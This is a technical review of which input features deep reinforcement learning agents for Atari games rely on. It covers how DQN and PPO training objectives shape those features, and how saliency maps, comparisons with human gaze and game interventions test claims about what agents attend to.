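# Which input features deep reinforcement learning agents rely on, and how the learning algorithm shapes them

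## How value-based and policy-gradient agents learn from game images

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to act by trial and error, with a numerical reward as its only feedback. Much of the research uses Atari 2600 console games from the 1970s and 1980s, which researchers run in an emulator. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained one network design on seven of these games. The network received the screen pixels, changes in score, a signal when the game ended and the list of possible actions. It beat earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three.

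An agent's score doesn't show which parts of the image its play depends on. One high-scoring agent may follow the ball while another follows something else on the screen that usually moves with the ball, and both can earn the same score until the game changes.

The learning algorithm may influence which input features an agent relies on. Value-based methods, such as DQN (deep Q-network, 2013), learn to predict the future reward for each action and pick the action with the highest prediction. Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), adjust the probabilities of actions directly, usually with the help of a learned prediction of future reward.

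In the game Breakout, used here as an example, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Each brick the ball hits disappears and earns points, and the player loses a life when they miss the ball.

### The loop and the image

At each time step $t$ the agent receives an observation $s_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$, and the game returns a reward $r_t$ and the next observation. The agent's policy, $\pi(a|s)$, is its rule for choosing: a probability for each action given the observation. The agent's aim is to maximise the expected return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

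$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a point earned 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point earned now. Mnih and colleagues also replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training, so that the same settings would work across games with different scoring. A Breakout brick worth seven points then counts as much as one worth one point.

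Both families of algorithm use the same three quantities. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. The state value $V(s)$ is the expected return from following the policy starting in $s$. Their difference, the advantage $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in that state.

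An Atari frame is a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels. The standard preprocessing converts each frame to greyscale, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks the four most recent frames, which makes 28,224 numbers in all. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) call this preprocessing canonical in *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The frames are stacked because a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving. Because the input is greyscale, an agent in a later experiment can detect repainted bricks only by a change in brightness.

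The image then passes through convolutional layers, which slide small filters across it and record where each filter's pattern occurs. A fully connected layer follows, in which every unit takes all the results as input. Together, these layers form the encoder. The 2013 network had two convolutional layers. A later version with three became the common design, and Such and colleagues used it for every algorithm they compared. A layer's representation of an image is the vector of activations it produces for that image. Output layers use the encoder's final vector to compute action values or probabilities, so they cannot use any information the encoder discards.

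### The value-based loss

DQN's output layer has one number per action, the predicted $Q(s,a;\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights of the network. Mnih and colleagues trained it by minimising a squared error:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y - Q(s,a;\theta))^2\big], \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

The target $y$ is the reward the agent just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. The network predicts that value using an older copy of its weights, $\theta^-$, which stays fixed during the update. If the game ends, the target is just the reward.

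The gradient measures how the loss changes with each weight, and training moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. DQN trains its encoder only on errors in predicted value. It treats the target as a constant, so the gradient flows back only through the current prediction $Q(s,a;\theta)$. Only the output for the action taken has an error, but all actions share the layers below, so an error in the predicted value of "left" also changes the features that "right" depends on.

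DQN limits how strongly any single error affects an update by clipping the gradient of the squared error. As Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) point out in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, this is equivalent to using a Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to 1 and linear beyond. An error of 3 therefore moves the prediction in the same direction as an error of 1, but no more strongly.

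The same paper introduced QR-DQN, which predicts many quantiles of the return for each action (such as the level that the return stays below 10% or 50% of the time), whereas DQN predicts only the mean. QR-DQN still chooses actions by the mean of those quantiles. Its encoder is trained on the errors of all the quantiles for the chosen action. Again, no gradient flows through the target, a practice that *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes as standard for DQN.

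DQN stores each step of play (observation, action, reward, next observation) in a replay buffer, which held the most recent million frames in the 2013 experiments. Each update uses a random sample of 32 stored steps. This breaks up the strong correlation between consecutive frames and lets the algorithm use each step many times. Most of the sampled steps come from earlier versions of the agent, which played differently. DQN can learn from them because it is off-policy, meaning that it estimates the value of always taking the best action, whatever policy produced the data. Even new data does not come from that greedy policy, because the agent sometimes takes a random action to explore.

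### The policy-gradient loss

A policy-gradient agent has an output layer, the actor, that gives a probability for each action, and usually a second output, the critic, that predicts $V(s)$. After a stretch of play the algorithm estimates the advantage of every action taken. A common estimate adds up the discounted rewards that followed, adds the critic's discounted prediction for the state where the stretch ended, and subtracts the critic's prediction for the state where the action began. Call the estimate $\hat{A}_t$. The basic loss is then

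$$L^{PG}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a_t|s_t;\theta)\,\hat{A}_t\big]$$

Minimising the policy-gradient loss raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers the probability of actions with negative advantage, in proportion to the size of the advantage. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) explains that subtracting a prediction of the state's value from the return makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average direction.

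The critic has to learn as well. When it shares an encoder with the actor, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, combine everything into one objective. Written as a loss, it is

$$L(\theta) = L^{policy}(\theta) + c_1\,\mathbb{E}\big[(V(s_t;\theta) - V_t^{targ})^2\big] - c_2\,\mathbb{E}\big[S[\pi](s_t)\big]$$

where $V_t^{targ}$ is the return that the critic should have predicted, $S$ is the entropy of the policy (high when the probabilities are even, which encourages exploration), and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fixed weights. The shared encoder thus receives gradients from the policy term, from the critic's squared error and from the entropy bonus. The policy term treats $\hat{A}_t$ as a plain number, so it sends no gradient through the critic's output.

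A2C (advantage actor-critic) uses $L^{PG}$ as the policy term and gathers experience from several copies of the game running in step, a synchronous version of the A3C algorithm from the 2016 paper. PPO puts a cap on how far one batch of experience can move the policy. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability that the current policy gives to the action taken, divided by the probability it had when the agent took it. PPO's policy term is

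$$L^{CLIP}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\big]$$

Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a good action had a probability of one third before the updates. Once the updates raise that probability above 0.40, the clipped term is smaller than the unclipped one and no longer changes with the weights. The sample then sends no policy gradient into the encoder, although its value error still sends a gradient there.

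A2C and PPO are on-policy, meaning they learn from the current policy's recent play. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes each PPO iteration as a fresh round of data collection followed by an inner loop of optimisation on that data. PPO is only approximately on-policy, because it makes several passes over each batch and the policy has already changed by the second pass. Still, the data is only minutes old, whereas data in a replay buffer can date from much earlier in training.

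An agent's loss does not determine whether it learns from fresh or replayed data. In the A3C work, Mnih and colleagues ran value-based Q-learning without a replay buffer, using parallel copies of the game to vary the data. *MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2024) builds on soft actor-critic, which has an explicit actor but learns off-policy from a replay buffer. MaDi's encoder takes gradients only from the critic's loss, so the actor chooses actions from features shaped only by value prediction. Comparing DQN with PPO changes the loss, the age of the data and several settings at once, so a difference between the two agents could come from any of these.

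### Two screens that differ only in their bricks

Two hypothetical Breakout screens show what the two losses require of an encoder. The ball and paddle are in the same places on both screens, with the ball falling to the left of the paddle, but one screen has 60 bricks left and the other has 10. More bricks mean more points still to win, so every action is worth more on the fuller screen. The example assumes that a wrong move reduces the expected return by the same amount on both screens, that these action values are correct for both kinds of agent, and that a policy-gradient agent currently gives each action a probability of one third.

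| Action | $Q$ with 60 bricks | $Q$ with 10 bricks | Advantage on either screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 12 | 6 | +2 |
| Stay | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Right | 8 | 2 | −2 |
| State value $V$ | 10 | 4 | |

The best action is "left" on both screens and the advantages are identical. The action values differ by 6 throughout.

Now suppose the encoder ignores the bricks and produces the same vector for both screens. DQN's output layer must then make the same three predictions for both. If the screens are equally common in training, the predictions that minimize squared error are the averages, 9, 7 and 5. Each is off by 3, so the loss is 9. For "left", the prediction is 3 too low on the fuller screen and 3 too high on the emptier one. The corrections for these two errors cancel in the output layer, because it receives the same vector for both screens. They generally do not cancel in the encoder, because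 the images differ where the bricks are, and one screen's correction to the weights that read that area is not offset by the other's. Error clipping shrinks each correction but keeps its sign. Training can reduce the loss further only by making the two vectors different.

The agent that ignores the bricks still plays these two screens perfectly, because its highest prediction, 9, is for "left", which is the right move on both. The value loss penalises it for an error that does not lower its score.

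The policy loss does not push the encoder to change in this way. If both screens produce the same vector, the actor gives the same probabilities for both, and the advantages raise the probability of "left" and lower that of "right" by the same amounts, so the updates from the two screens don't conflict. But the policy loss doesn't push the encoder to ignore the bricks either. An untrained encoder with random weights will already give somewhat different vectors for the two screens, and the policy loss does not penalise that difference.

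The critic has to predict 10 on one screen and 4 on the other, but from a single shared vector it can do no better than 7 on both, so it makes the same errors of 3 as DQN. In an A2C or PPO agent with a shared encoder, those errors also train the encoder, with weight $c_1$. The poor baseline also makes the actor's learning noisier. If the advantage estimates use full returns, the three actions on the fuller screen now seem to have advantages of +5, +3 and +1, so a single sample of "right", the worst move, would raise its probability. The update is still correct when averaged over all three actions. So the losses alone do not predict that PPO agents will ignore bricks. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) found that trained DQN agents depend on the bricks more than trained PPO agents do, but an explanation has to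 involve more than the presence or absence of a value loss.

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar case in a real game. In Ninja, a platform game with computer-generated levels, the agent earns 10 points for reaching a goal that always lies to its right. Two levels open on equivalent scenes, one with a black background and one with a blue one, and the best action in both is to move right. A PPO agent needs 24 steps to finish the black level and 50 to finish the blue one. With an illustrative discount factor of 0.99, the opening screens would be worth about 7.9 and 6.1. The agent cannot see the rest of the level, so to predict both values correctly it has to memorise which background goes with the shorter level. Raileanu and Fergus argue that advantages vary less than values with the number of steps remaining,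 and they give the actor and the critic separate encoders.

Real Breakout is more complicated than the invented version. Losing a life forfeits more reward when there is more left to win, so the advantages would not match exactly. A skilled player also sometimes aims for a gap in the wall, which makes the bricks relevant to the action. Even so, some features matter for the action, such as the position of the ball relative to the paddle, while others matter mainly for the value, such as how many bricks remain.

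### What it means to rely on a feature

An agent's feature reliance is how much its behaviour changes when a given input feature changes. In a value-based agent, reliance on a value feature can affect actions because the differences between the actions' values are small compared with the values themselves. In the example, the agent predicts 12 for "left" and 10 for "stay". If repainting the bricks lowered only the prediction for "left", to 9, the agent would stay still and miss the ball. If it lowered all three predictions by 3, the agent would act as before.

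A distractor is an input feature whose value affects neither the optimal action nor the optimal value. Grooten and colleagues call a single pixel a distraction in a given state if no change to that pixel alone would alter the optimal policy or the optimal action values. Taken literally, this is too broad, because changing one pixel of a ball several pixels wide would not hide the ball, so each of the ball's pixels could count as a distraction. The definition works better for whole features. In Breakout, the colour of the bricks is then a distractor, but the number of bricks is not, because it affects the optimal value even when it does not affect the next move.

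A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right action during training but stops doing so when the environment changes. The standard example is an image classifier that appears to recognise an object but is responding to a label printed at the bottom of the photographs. Beylier and colleagues call this by its usual name, the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. The background in Ninja is a similar cue for estimating value. It has no causal effect on how much a state is worth, but it predicts the worth of the levels in the training set, and a policy that shares an encoder with the critic can learn to use it.

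Saliency maps are one of three ways researchers find out what an agent relies on. A saliency map scores each pixel by its estimated influence on the network's output or on an inner layer. Some methods compute the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, some blur or mask patches of the image and measure the change, and layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the output score backwards through the layers to the pixels. Adding up the scores over an object gives its share of the saliency, which researchers often call the agent's attention to the object. Saliency maps cover the whole image at once and require no change to the game, so they are good for suggesting hypotheses. However, the results can vary with the method and with the size, colour and edges of objects, and Beylier and colleagues caution that attention profiles alone cannot establish that the policy uses a feature.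 A map from a layer that the actor and critic share is also ambiguous, because high saliency on the bricks might reflect the value prediction, the choice of action or both.

An intervention tests directly whether an agent relies on a feature by deliberately changing one element of the game or image, such as the color of the bricks, and measuring the effect on the score. If play collapses, the change caused it, but perhaps only because the new image is unlike anything in training. Making a change of similar size elsewhere on the screen helps rule this out. If play does not change, the agent may still register the feature. For example, all its predicted values may fall together. Broad interventions reveal little about particular features. Such and colleagues added increasing noise to the whole observation, which measures general robustness but not reliance on the ball or the bricks specifically.

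Analysis of representations examines the vectors that the encoder produces. A researcher can measure the distance between the vectors for two screens, or train a small separate model to predict the number of bricks from a screen's vector. This is the most direct way to check whether an encoder merges the two Breakout screens or keeps them apart. It shows which information is available to the output layers, but not whether they use it. For example, an actor may give almost no weight to the brick count even when it can be recovered from the vector.

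## What saliency maps showed about Atari agents, and how they compare with human gaze

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) began the systematic use of saliency maps on Atari agents with *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, which appeared online in 2017. Earlier gradient-based maps of these agents were often too noisy to interpret, so Greydanus and colleagues made theirs by blurring patches of the screen. Three years later, another group compared maps of this kind with the eye movements of expert players. Studies from 2025 and 2026 qualify parts of both papers.

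### Blurring the screen patch by patch

The agents were trained with A3C, and their actor and critic shared one network. At each step, the network received one greyscale frame of 80 by 80 pixels, and a recurrent layer (an LSTM) carried over information from earlier frames.

To score the patch around pixel $(i,j)$, the method first makes a blurred copy $A(I_t)$ of the current frame $I_t$. It then mixes the two images using a mask $M(i,j)$, a Gaussian bump that is strongest at $(i,j)$ and fades out with a standard deviation of 5 pixels:

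$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot \big(1 - M(i,j)\big) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The result is the original frame with one blurry spot. The network runs again on this frame, with all earlier frames left as they were, and the patch's score for the actor is half the squared change in its output:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \big\rVert^2$$

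Here $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the last frame blurred, and $\pi_u$ is the vector of logits, the numbers (one per action) that softmax converts into probabilities. The critic's score is half the squared change in its predicted value. Greydanus and colleagues computed a score at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 runs of the network per frame, and enlarged the result to cover the screen.

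The method blurs patches of the image because covering them with a grey square would add edges and a colour that the network might react to. Blurring the ball mostly makes its position less certain. But blurring a large area of uniform colour changes nothing, so empty background scores close to zero whatever the agent has learned.

The formula also counts some changes that don't affect behaviour. Suppose an actor's logits for three actions are 2, 1 and 0. If blurring the ball changes them to 1, 1 and 0, the score is 0.5, and the probability of the first action falls from 0.67 to 0.42. If blurring something else changes them to 3, 2 and 1, the score is 1.5, but the probabilities stay the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

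The same thing happens with a DQN agent whenever a blur shifts all its action values together. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, raised this ambiguity and measured the two parts separately. As a sanity check on DQN agents for four games, they also replaced the learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer, to see whether the maps changed. Maps from the Greydanus method depended less on the output layer's weights than maps made by blacking out patches, possibly because a random output layer still reacts to any large change in the encoder's vector. If so, these maps partly show what the encoder registers, whether or not the actor uses it.

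### What the maps showed in six games

Greydanus and colleagues recorded three episodes of 2,000 frames each for agents that played Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders well above human level, and looked through the videos for patterns.

The Pong agent beat the built-in opponent in over 95% of games, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching it play, the researchers thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But while the agent was lining up this shot, the saliency was almost entirely on its own paddle, with very little on the ball. After the shot, the saliency moved to the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works against this one predictable opponent. That may be right, but they did not test it by changing the opponent. The low saliency on the ball may also be due to the method,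 which blurs only the current frame. An agent that remembers where the ball was a moment ago can play without seeing it clearly in that frame. In a separate test, the researchers shrank the contents of the LSTM's memory by 1% and found that this changed the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle. They called that result preliminary, since the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

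Researchers watching the agent play Space Invaders could not tell whether it was aiming at individual aliens or spraying shots at dense groups. The actor's saliency map highlighted a particular alien before the agent fired at it, and the critic's map highlighted the same alien later, shortly before the reward arrived.

Strong Breakout agents often dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball bounces around above the bricks and scores quickly. The critic's saliency map was almost blank until the far left of the wall suddenly became salient, although one would expect likely tunnel sites to be salient from early in the game. The far left then stayed salient for the next 70 frames.

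The researchers also saved copies of the agents every ten million frames during training. Early maps were diffuse. As the Breakout agent improved, the actor's saliency concentrated on the ball and paddle, while the critic's gathered in the upper left corner, where the tunnel goes. Half-trained Space Invaders agents had most of their saliency on the shields above their ship and fired upward without aiming. In Pong the maps shifted only slightly, towards the ball. Across games, the actor's most salient regions were generally very different from the critic's.

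The Breakout result fits the two-screen example in the previous section, where the bricks mattered for the value and the ball's position mattered for the move. The actor and critic maps differed even though the two shared one network. But this difference is a visual impression from a few agents. The actor's scores are in logits and the critic's are in predicted reward, so we can compare which regions are bright in each map, but not how bright they are.

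In three other games the agents never reached human level, and the maps suggested why:

- In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents had saliency on the corridors they had cleared and none on the ghosts. The researchers then noticed that the agent's reward for being caught was zero, so it got no direct penalty for it.
- In Frostbite, where the player jumps between ice floes, saliency was on the goal at the top of the screen and not on the next floe.
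- In Enduro, a racing game, it was on the distant mountains and not on the car ahead.

### A planted cue

All of these readings depend on the maps being correct, and nobody knew independently which features the agents used. Greydanus and colleagues therefore built a test case where they did know. They added a row of pixels to the top of each frame that encoded the most probable action of a strong "expert" agent, then trained new agents to predict the expert's actions. Control agents got the same training, but with random values in those pixels.

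An agent that uses the hint pixels as a shortcut would play badly without them. After three million frames, agents with informative hints and agents with uninformative ones both scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by their play. The saliency maps clearly distinguished them in all three games, showing strong saliency on the hint pixels only for the agents with informative hints.

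Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only in this case, where they had inserted the feature themselves. The case was also easy, because the cue was perfectly reliable and in a fixed place away from the action, and the agents learned by imitation, not from reward. The test shows that the method can find a strong shortcut, but not that it can distinguish between two features that move together, such as the ball and a paddle following it. Later researchers who changed the games found that saliency maps can mislead.

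The next experiment tested whether saliency maps help people judge an agent's strategy. Thirty-one students at Oregon State University watched videos of a hint-reading agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without the maps and then with them, and said which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Hint-reading agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
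| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

After seeing the maps, 18 of the 31 students picked the right agent, up from 11 before. Before seeing the maps, 67.7% said the hint-reading agent mainly used the ball, and afterwards 67.7% said it mainly used the hint pixels. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement could come from a second viewing, although many students mentioned the coloured dots when explaining why they changed their minds.

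### Agents with attention layers of their own

Some researchers built the map into the agent, so their maps describe the modified agent rather than standard DQN or PPO. Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, added a layer to PPO agents that multiplies the encoder's features at each screen location by a learned weight, and these weights form the map. One version scored about as well as ordinary PPO on six games (624 against 618 in Breakout) but gave coarse maps. Another gave sharp maps but scored far lower in some games (866 against 6,949 in BeamRider). When they compared several such designs with human eye fixations, no design was best overall. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, made the agent draw all its information through an attention bottleneck.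 Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, argued that the maps in such agents are displaced from the objects they should mark because ordinary convolutional filters overlap. They used non-overlapping filters ahead of the attention layer and tested the design on 57 games.

### Comparing agents with expert players

In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020; final version 2021) measured saliency maps rather than just inspecting them by eye. They trained 540 PPO agents on Breakout, Freeway, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man, Montezuma's Revenge and Seaquest, and made the maps with the Greydanus method.

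The human data came from Atari-HEAD, a set of eye-tracking recordings in which people played almost frame by frame, with time to look before each move. Agents reach different game states from people, so Guo and colleagues trained a network to predict where an expert would look on any given screen. On recordings held out from training, its predictions correlated with real gaze at 0.562. They applied it to 100 screens per game from a trained agent's play and compared its map $Q$ with the agent's map $P$ in two ways:

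$$CC(P,Q) = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(P,Q)}{\sigma_P\,\sigma_Q}, \qquad KL(P,Q) = \sum_{i,j} Q(i,j)\,\log\frac{Q(i,j)}{P(i,j)}$$

The first is the ordinary correlation between the maps, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls when the agent's saliency misses something people look at or covers something they don't. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (shown here without a small constant that prevents division by zero), which is lower for better matches and grows mainly when the agent's map is dark where people look. Guo and colleagues wanted the second measure because people can keep track of things without looking at them, so extra saliency isn't necessarily a mistake.

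Agents trained from different random seeds had nearly the same saliency maps, with an average correlation of 0.924. The maps' correlation with predicted human gaze rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 after it. The correlation before training was more than half the final value only because an untrained network already reacts to the same bright, high-contrast objects that people look at.

Similarity to gaze also rose and fell with the score. Over ten checkpoints in training, the two correlated at 0.813 on average. As a control, Guo and colleagues measured how similar the agents' maps were to a simple map of motion on the screen, and the average there was 0.404. The individual games differ a lot:

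| Game | Score and similarity to gaze | Score and similarity to motion | Discount factor with most gaze-like maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.9 |
| Freeway | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.9 and 0.99 |
| Frostbite | 0.79 | −0.09 | 0.7 (0.5 by KL) |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.9 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | no score | no score | 0.99 |
| Seaquest | 0.82 | −0.12 | 0.5 |

In Breakout, the saliency maps' similarity to motion correlates with the score almost as strongly as their similarity to human gaze does. Any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate, whether or not one causes the other. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents' maps became more like human gaze even though the agents never scored a point.

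The last column comes from agents trained with discount factors between 0.1 and 0.9999. Averaged over the games, maps were most human-like at 0.9, where a point 10 steps away is worth about a third of a point now and a point 100 steps away is worth almost nothing. In Breakout, saliency was mainly on the ball at 0.9, on the display of remaining lives at 0.9999, and on both at the default of 0.99. In Seaquest, a submarine game, agents trained above 0.9 also had saliency on the oxygen bar. Agents trained at 0.9 scored 15% higher than the default in Seaquest and 18% higher in Ms. Pac-Man. Those trained at 0.9999 played poorly, so failed learning may partly explain their maps. Still, changing the discount factor changed the maps considerably under the same algorithm, so DQN and PPO have to be compared at the same discount factor before a difference in their maps can be attributed to the algorithm.

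Guo and colleagues also looked at 24 trained models from other projects, including DQN, Rainbow (an extension of DQN), A2C and two evolutionary algorithms. Better-scoring models again had more gaze-like maps, with correlations between score and similarity to gaze ranging from 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man to 0.30 in Frostbite, which was not statistically significant. For this comparison they cropped out the score display, because value-based agents such as DQN tend to have saliency there. Cropping made the comparison with gaze fairer, but it also removed one of the places where value-based and policy-gradient agents seem to differ. In Breakout, for instance, the score indicates roughly how many bricks are left, which helps predict value. The amount of saliency on the score also depends on the saliency method. On modified versions of Pong, Beylier and colleagues found more saliency on the agent's score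 with perturbation and gradient maps than with layer-wise relevance propagation.

### What resemblance to human gaze establishes

A saliency map that resembles human gaze is evidence that the agent's output is sensitive to objects that matter for play, since experts look at such objects, but it is weaker evidence about how the agent uses them. In the planted-cue test, some frames showed saliency on both the hint pixels and the ball, so an agent can take a shortcut and still have a map that partly matches human gaze. Maier and colleagues describe eye-tracking as a behavioural surrogate, not the machine's own computation.

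To diagnose agents' mistakes, Guo and colleagues compared how closely saliency maps matched human gaze just before an agent lost a life and during ordinary play. In Montezuma's Revenge the match was weaker before a death, which suggests that the agent missed the danger. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest it was stronger, which suggests that the agent detected the danger but chose a bad action. The comparison is a sensible way to find cases worth testing, but high saliency on a ghost doesn't show that the agent has learned that ghosts are dangerous.

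A mismatch between an agent's saliency map and human gaze is also hard to interpret, because people remember where things are and see them in their peripheral vision, and gaze data records neither. In *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, Krauss and Yairi (2025) tried to avoid this problem by inferring attention from actions. They trained networks to predict the next action of human players, and of agents trained with a variant of DQN, from a small part of the screen's features, so that each network had to learn which part was most informative. On six games, the resulting maps for human players overlapped with human gaze 3.26 times as much as chance, and the maps for agents 2.49 times as much. The agents' actions also depended on more of the screen than people's did, which agrees with Guo and colleagues' findings, but Krauss and Yairi think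 that comparisons with gaze alone may exaggerate the gap. *CR-Eyes* (2026), a model designed to sample the screen as people do, still differs systematically from human players in where its saliency falls.

Krauss and Yairi then trained new DQN-type agents that could see only 16% of the features on average. With a mask based on human actions, the agents did about as well as unmasked ones or slightly better. With a mask of the same size based on gaze, they did badly in all six games, and in five of them they did worse than agents given the reverse of the action-based mask. Each condition had only three runs, but the result makes sense in Space Invaders, where the predicted gaze is mostly on the aliens and not on the player's cannon. An agent has to find the cannon in the image, even though a person knows where it is without looking at it.

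## Testing saliency claims by changing the game

Greydanus and colleagues inferred from saliency maps that their Pong agent had memorised a winning routine and that their Space Invaders agent aimed at particular aliens, but they did not change either game to check. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found that it was normal to draw such conclusions without testing them, and then altered two games to test what the maps seemed to show.

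### How often researchers tested their readings

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers for claims about agents that rested on one of four kinds of saliency map: gradient maps, blurring maps, maps made by masking whole objects, and maps from attention layers inside the agent. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. All 46 treated the salient areas as the agent's focus, 40 also explained the agent's behaviour, and 3 came with further experimental evidence.

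The 7% that later papers quote comes from three out of 46 claims, or 6.5%. Beylier and colleagues describe it as the share of interpretability claims that were experimentally verified, which is broader than what the survey measured. The survey covered only claims up to 2019 that were based on saliency maps of game-playing agents, and it counted attempts to test them, whatever the result.

In one of the three tests, researchers suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low, so they watched more games, without changing them, and saw that it mostly died of suffocation. The other two tests changed the game. In Ms. Pac-Man, researchers added a pellet beside the agent's usual route, and the agent left it uneaten. In Space Invaders, researchers inverted the formation of ships, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. So only two of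 the 46 claims, about 4%, had been tested by an intervention.

Some claims were hard to test as worded. One was that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues could not see what observation would count against the claim that the agent "misunderstood" the diver.

### From a map to a hypothesis

Their remedy starts by stating each claim in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, which implies that the agent has learned a certain representation, which leads to a certain behaviour. For Breakout, the hypothesis is that salient bricks mean the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and moves its paddle to send the ball there.

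The next step is to intervene on the objects named in the hypothesis. Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox, a set of reimplemented Atari games that let researchers set any part of the game's state. They moved an object, and the game then drew the new screen. Saliency methods instead alter the finished image, and a blurred patch doesn't correspond to any state of the game.

They distinguish three kinds of change. A distortion alters pixels but not the game. A semantics-preserving intervention, such as mirroring the whole Breakout screen, alters the game but keeps the relationship under study. A "fat-hand" intervention alters more than the researcher intended. For example, teleporting the player also changes its distance from every enemy.

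Finally, they measured the average saliency in a box around the object and compared it with what the hypothesis predicted. They used A2C agents trained for 40 million steps and repeated the measurements with gradient, blurring and object-masking maps. They call the choice of A2C arbitrary and do not compare algorithms.

### A tunnel, a score and some enemies

In Breakout, the tunnel, a gap in the wall, was strongly salient. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the saliency should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole wall, and saliency on the tunnel weakened when it moved left and strengthened when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, which might have explained this, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original saliency pattern still did not carry over.

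This is evidence against a general ability to recognise tunnels. The agent may still have learned to aim at a tunnel in its usual place, since an agent that always digs in one spot never trains on a tunnel elsewhere. The experiment also measured only saliency, so it does not show where the agent sent the ball.

The second case did measure behaviour. In Amidar, the player covers a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The game is deterministic, so the agent might have been using the score to look up its next move. Atrey and colleagues changed the score display in four ways and averaged the results over 50 runs of 1,000 steps each. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency on the score.

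| Change to the displayed score | Object masking | Blurring | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | – |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and counts down | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

All four changes affected the reward, usually because the agent died early, while saliency on the score stayed close to its normal course. It was therefore correct to infer from the saliency map that the agent relied on the score display, but the map could not show how much a particular change would hurt play.

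The paper's main text describes the object-masking correlations as insignificant for all but one intervention, but its appendix lists p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Those p-values match a calculation that wrongly treats 1,000 successive steps as independent, so the size of the correlations is a better guide, and even the largest accounts for only about 8% of the variation.

The third case tested the impression that Amidar's enemies become more salient as they approach the player. In object-masking maps over 1,000 frames, one of the five enemies was clearly more salient when near (the correlation between distance and saliency was −0.275), and another was slightly less salient when near (0.119). A third value, printed as −0.298, is probably a misprint for −0.030, given its p-value of 0.35. Atrey and colleagues conclude that there is no correlation. That is too strong for the blurring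 maps, where all five enemies were somewhat more salient when near, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32.

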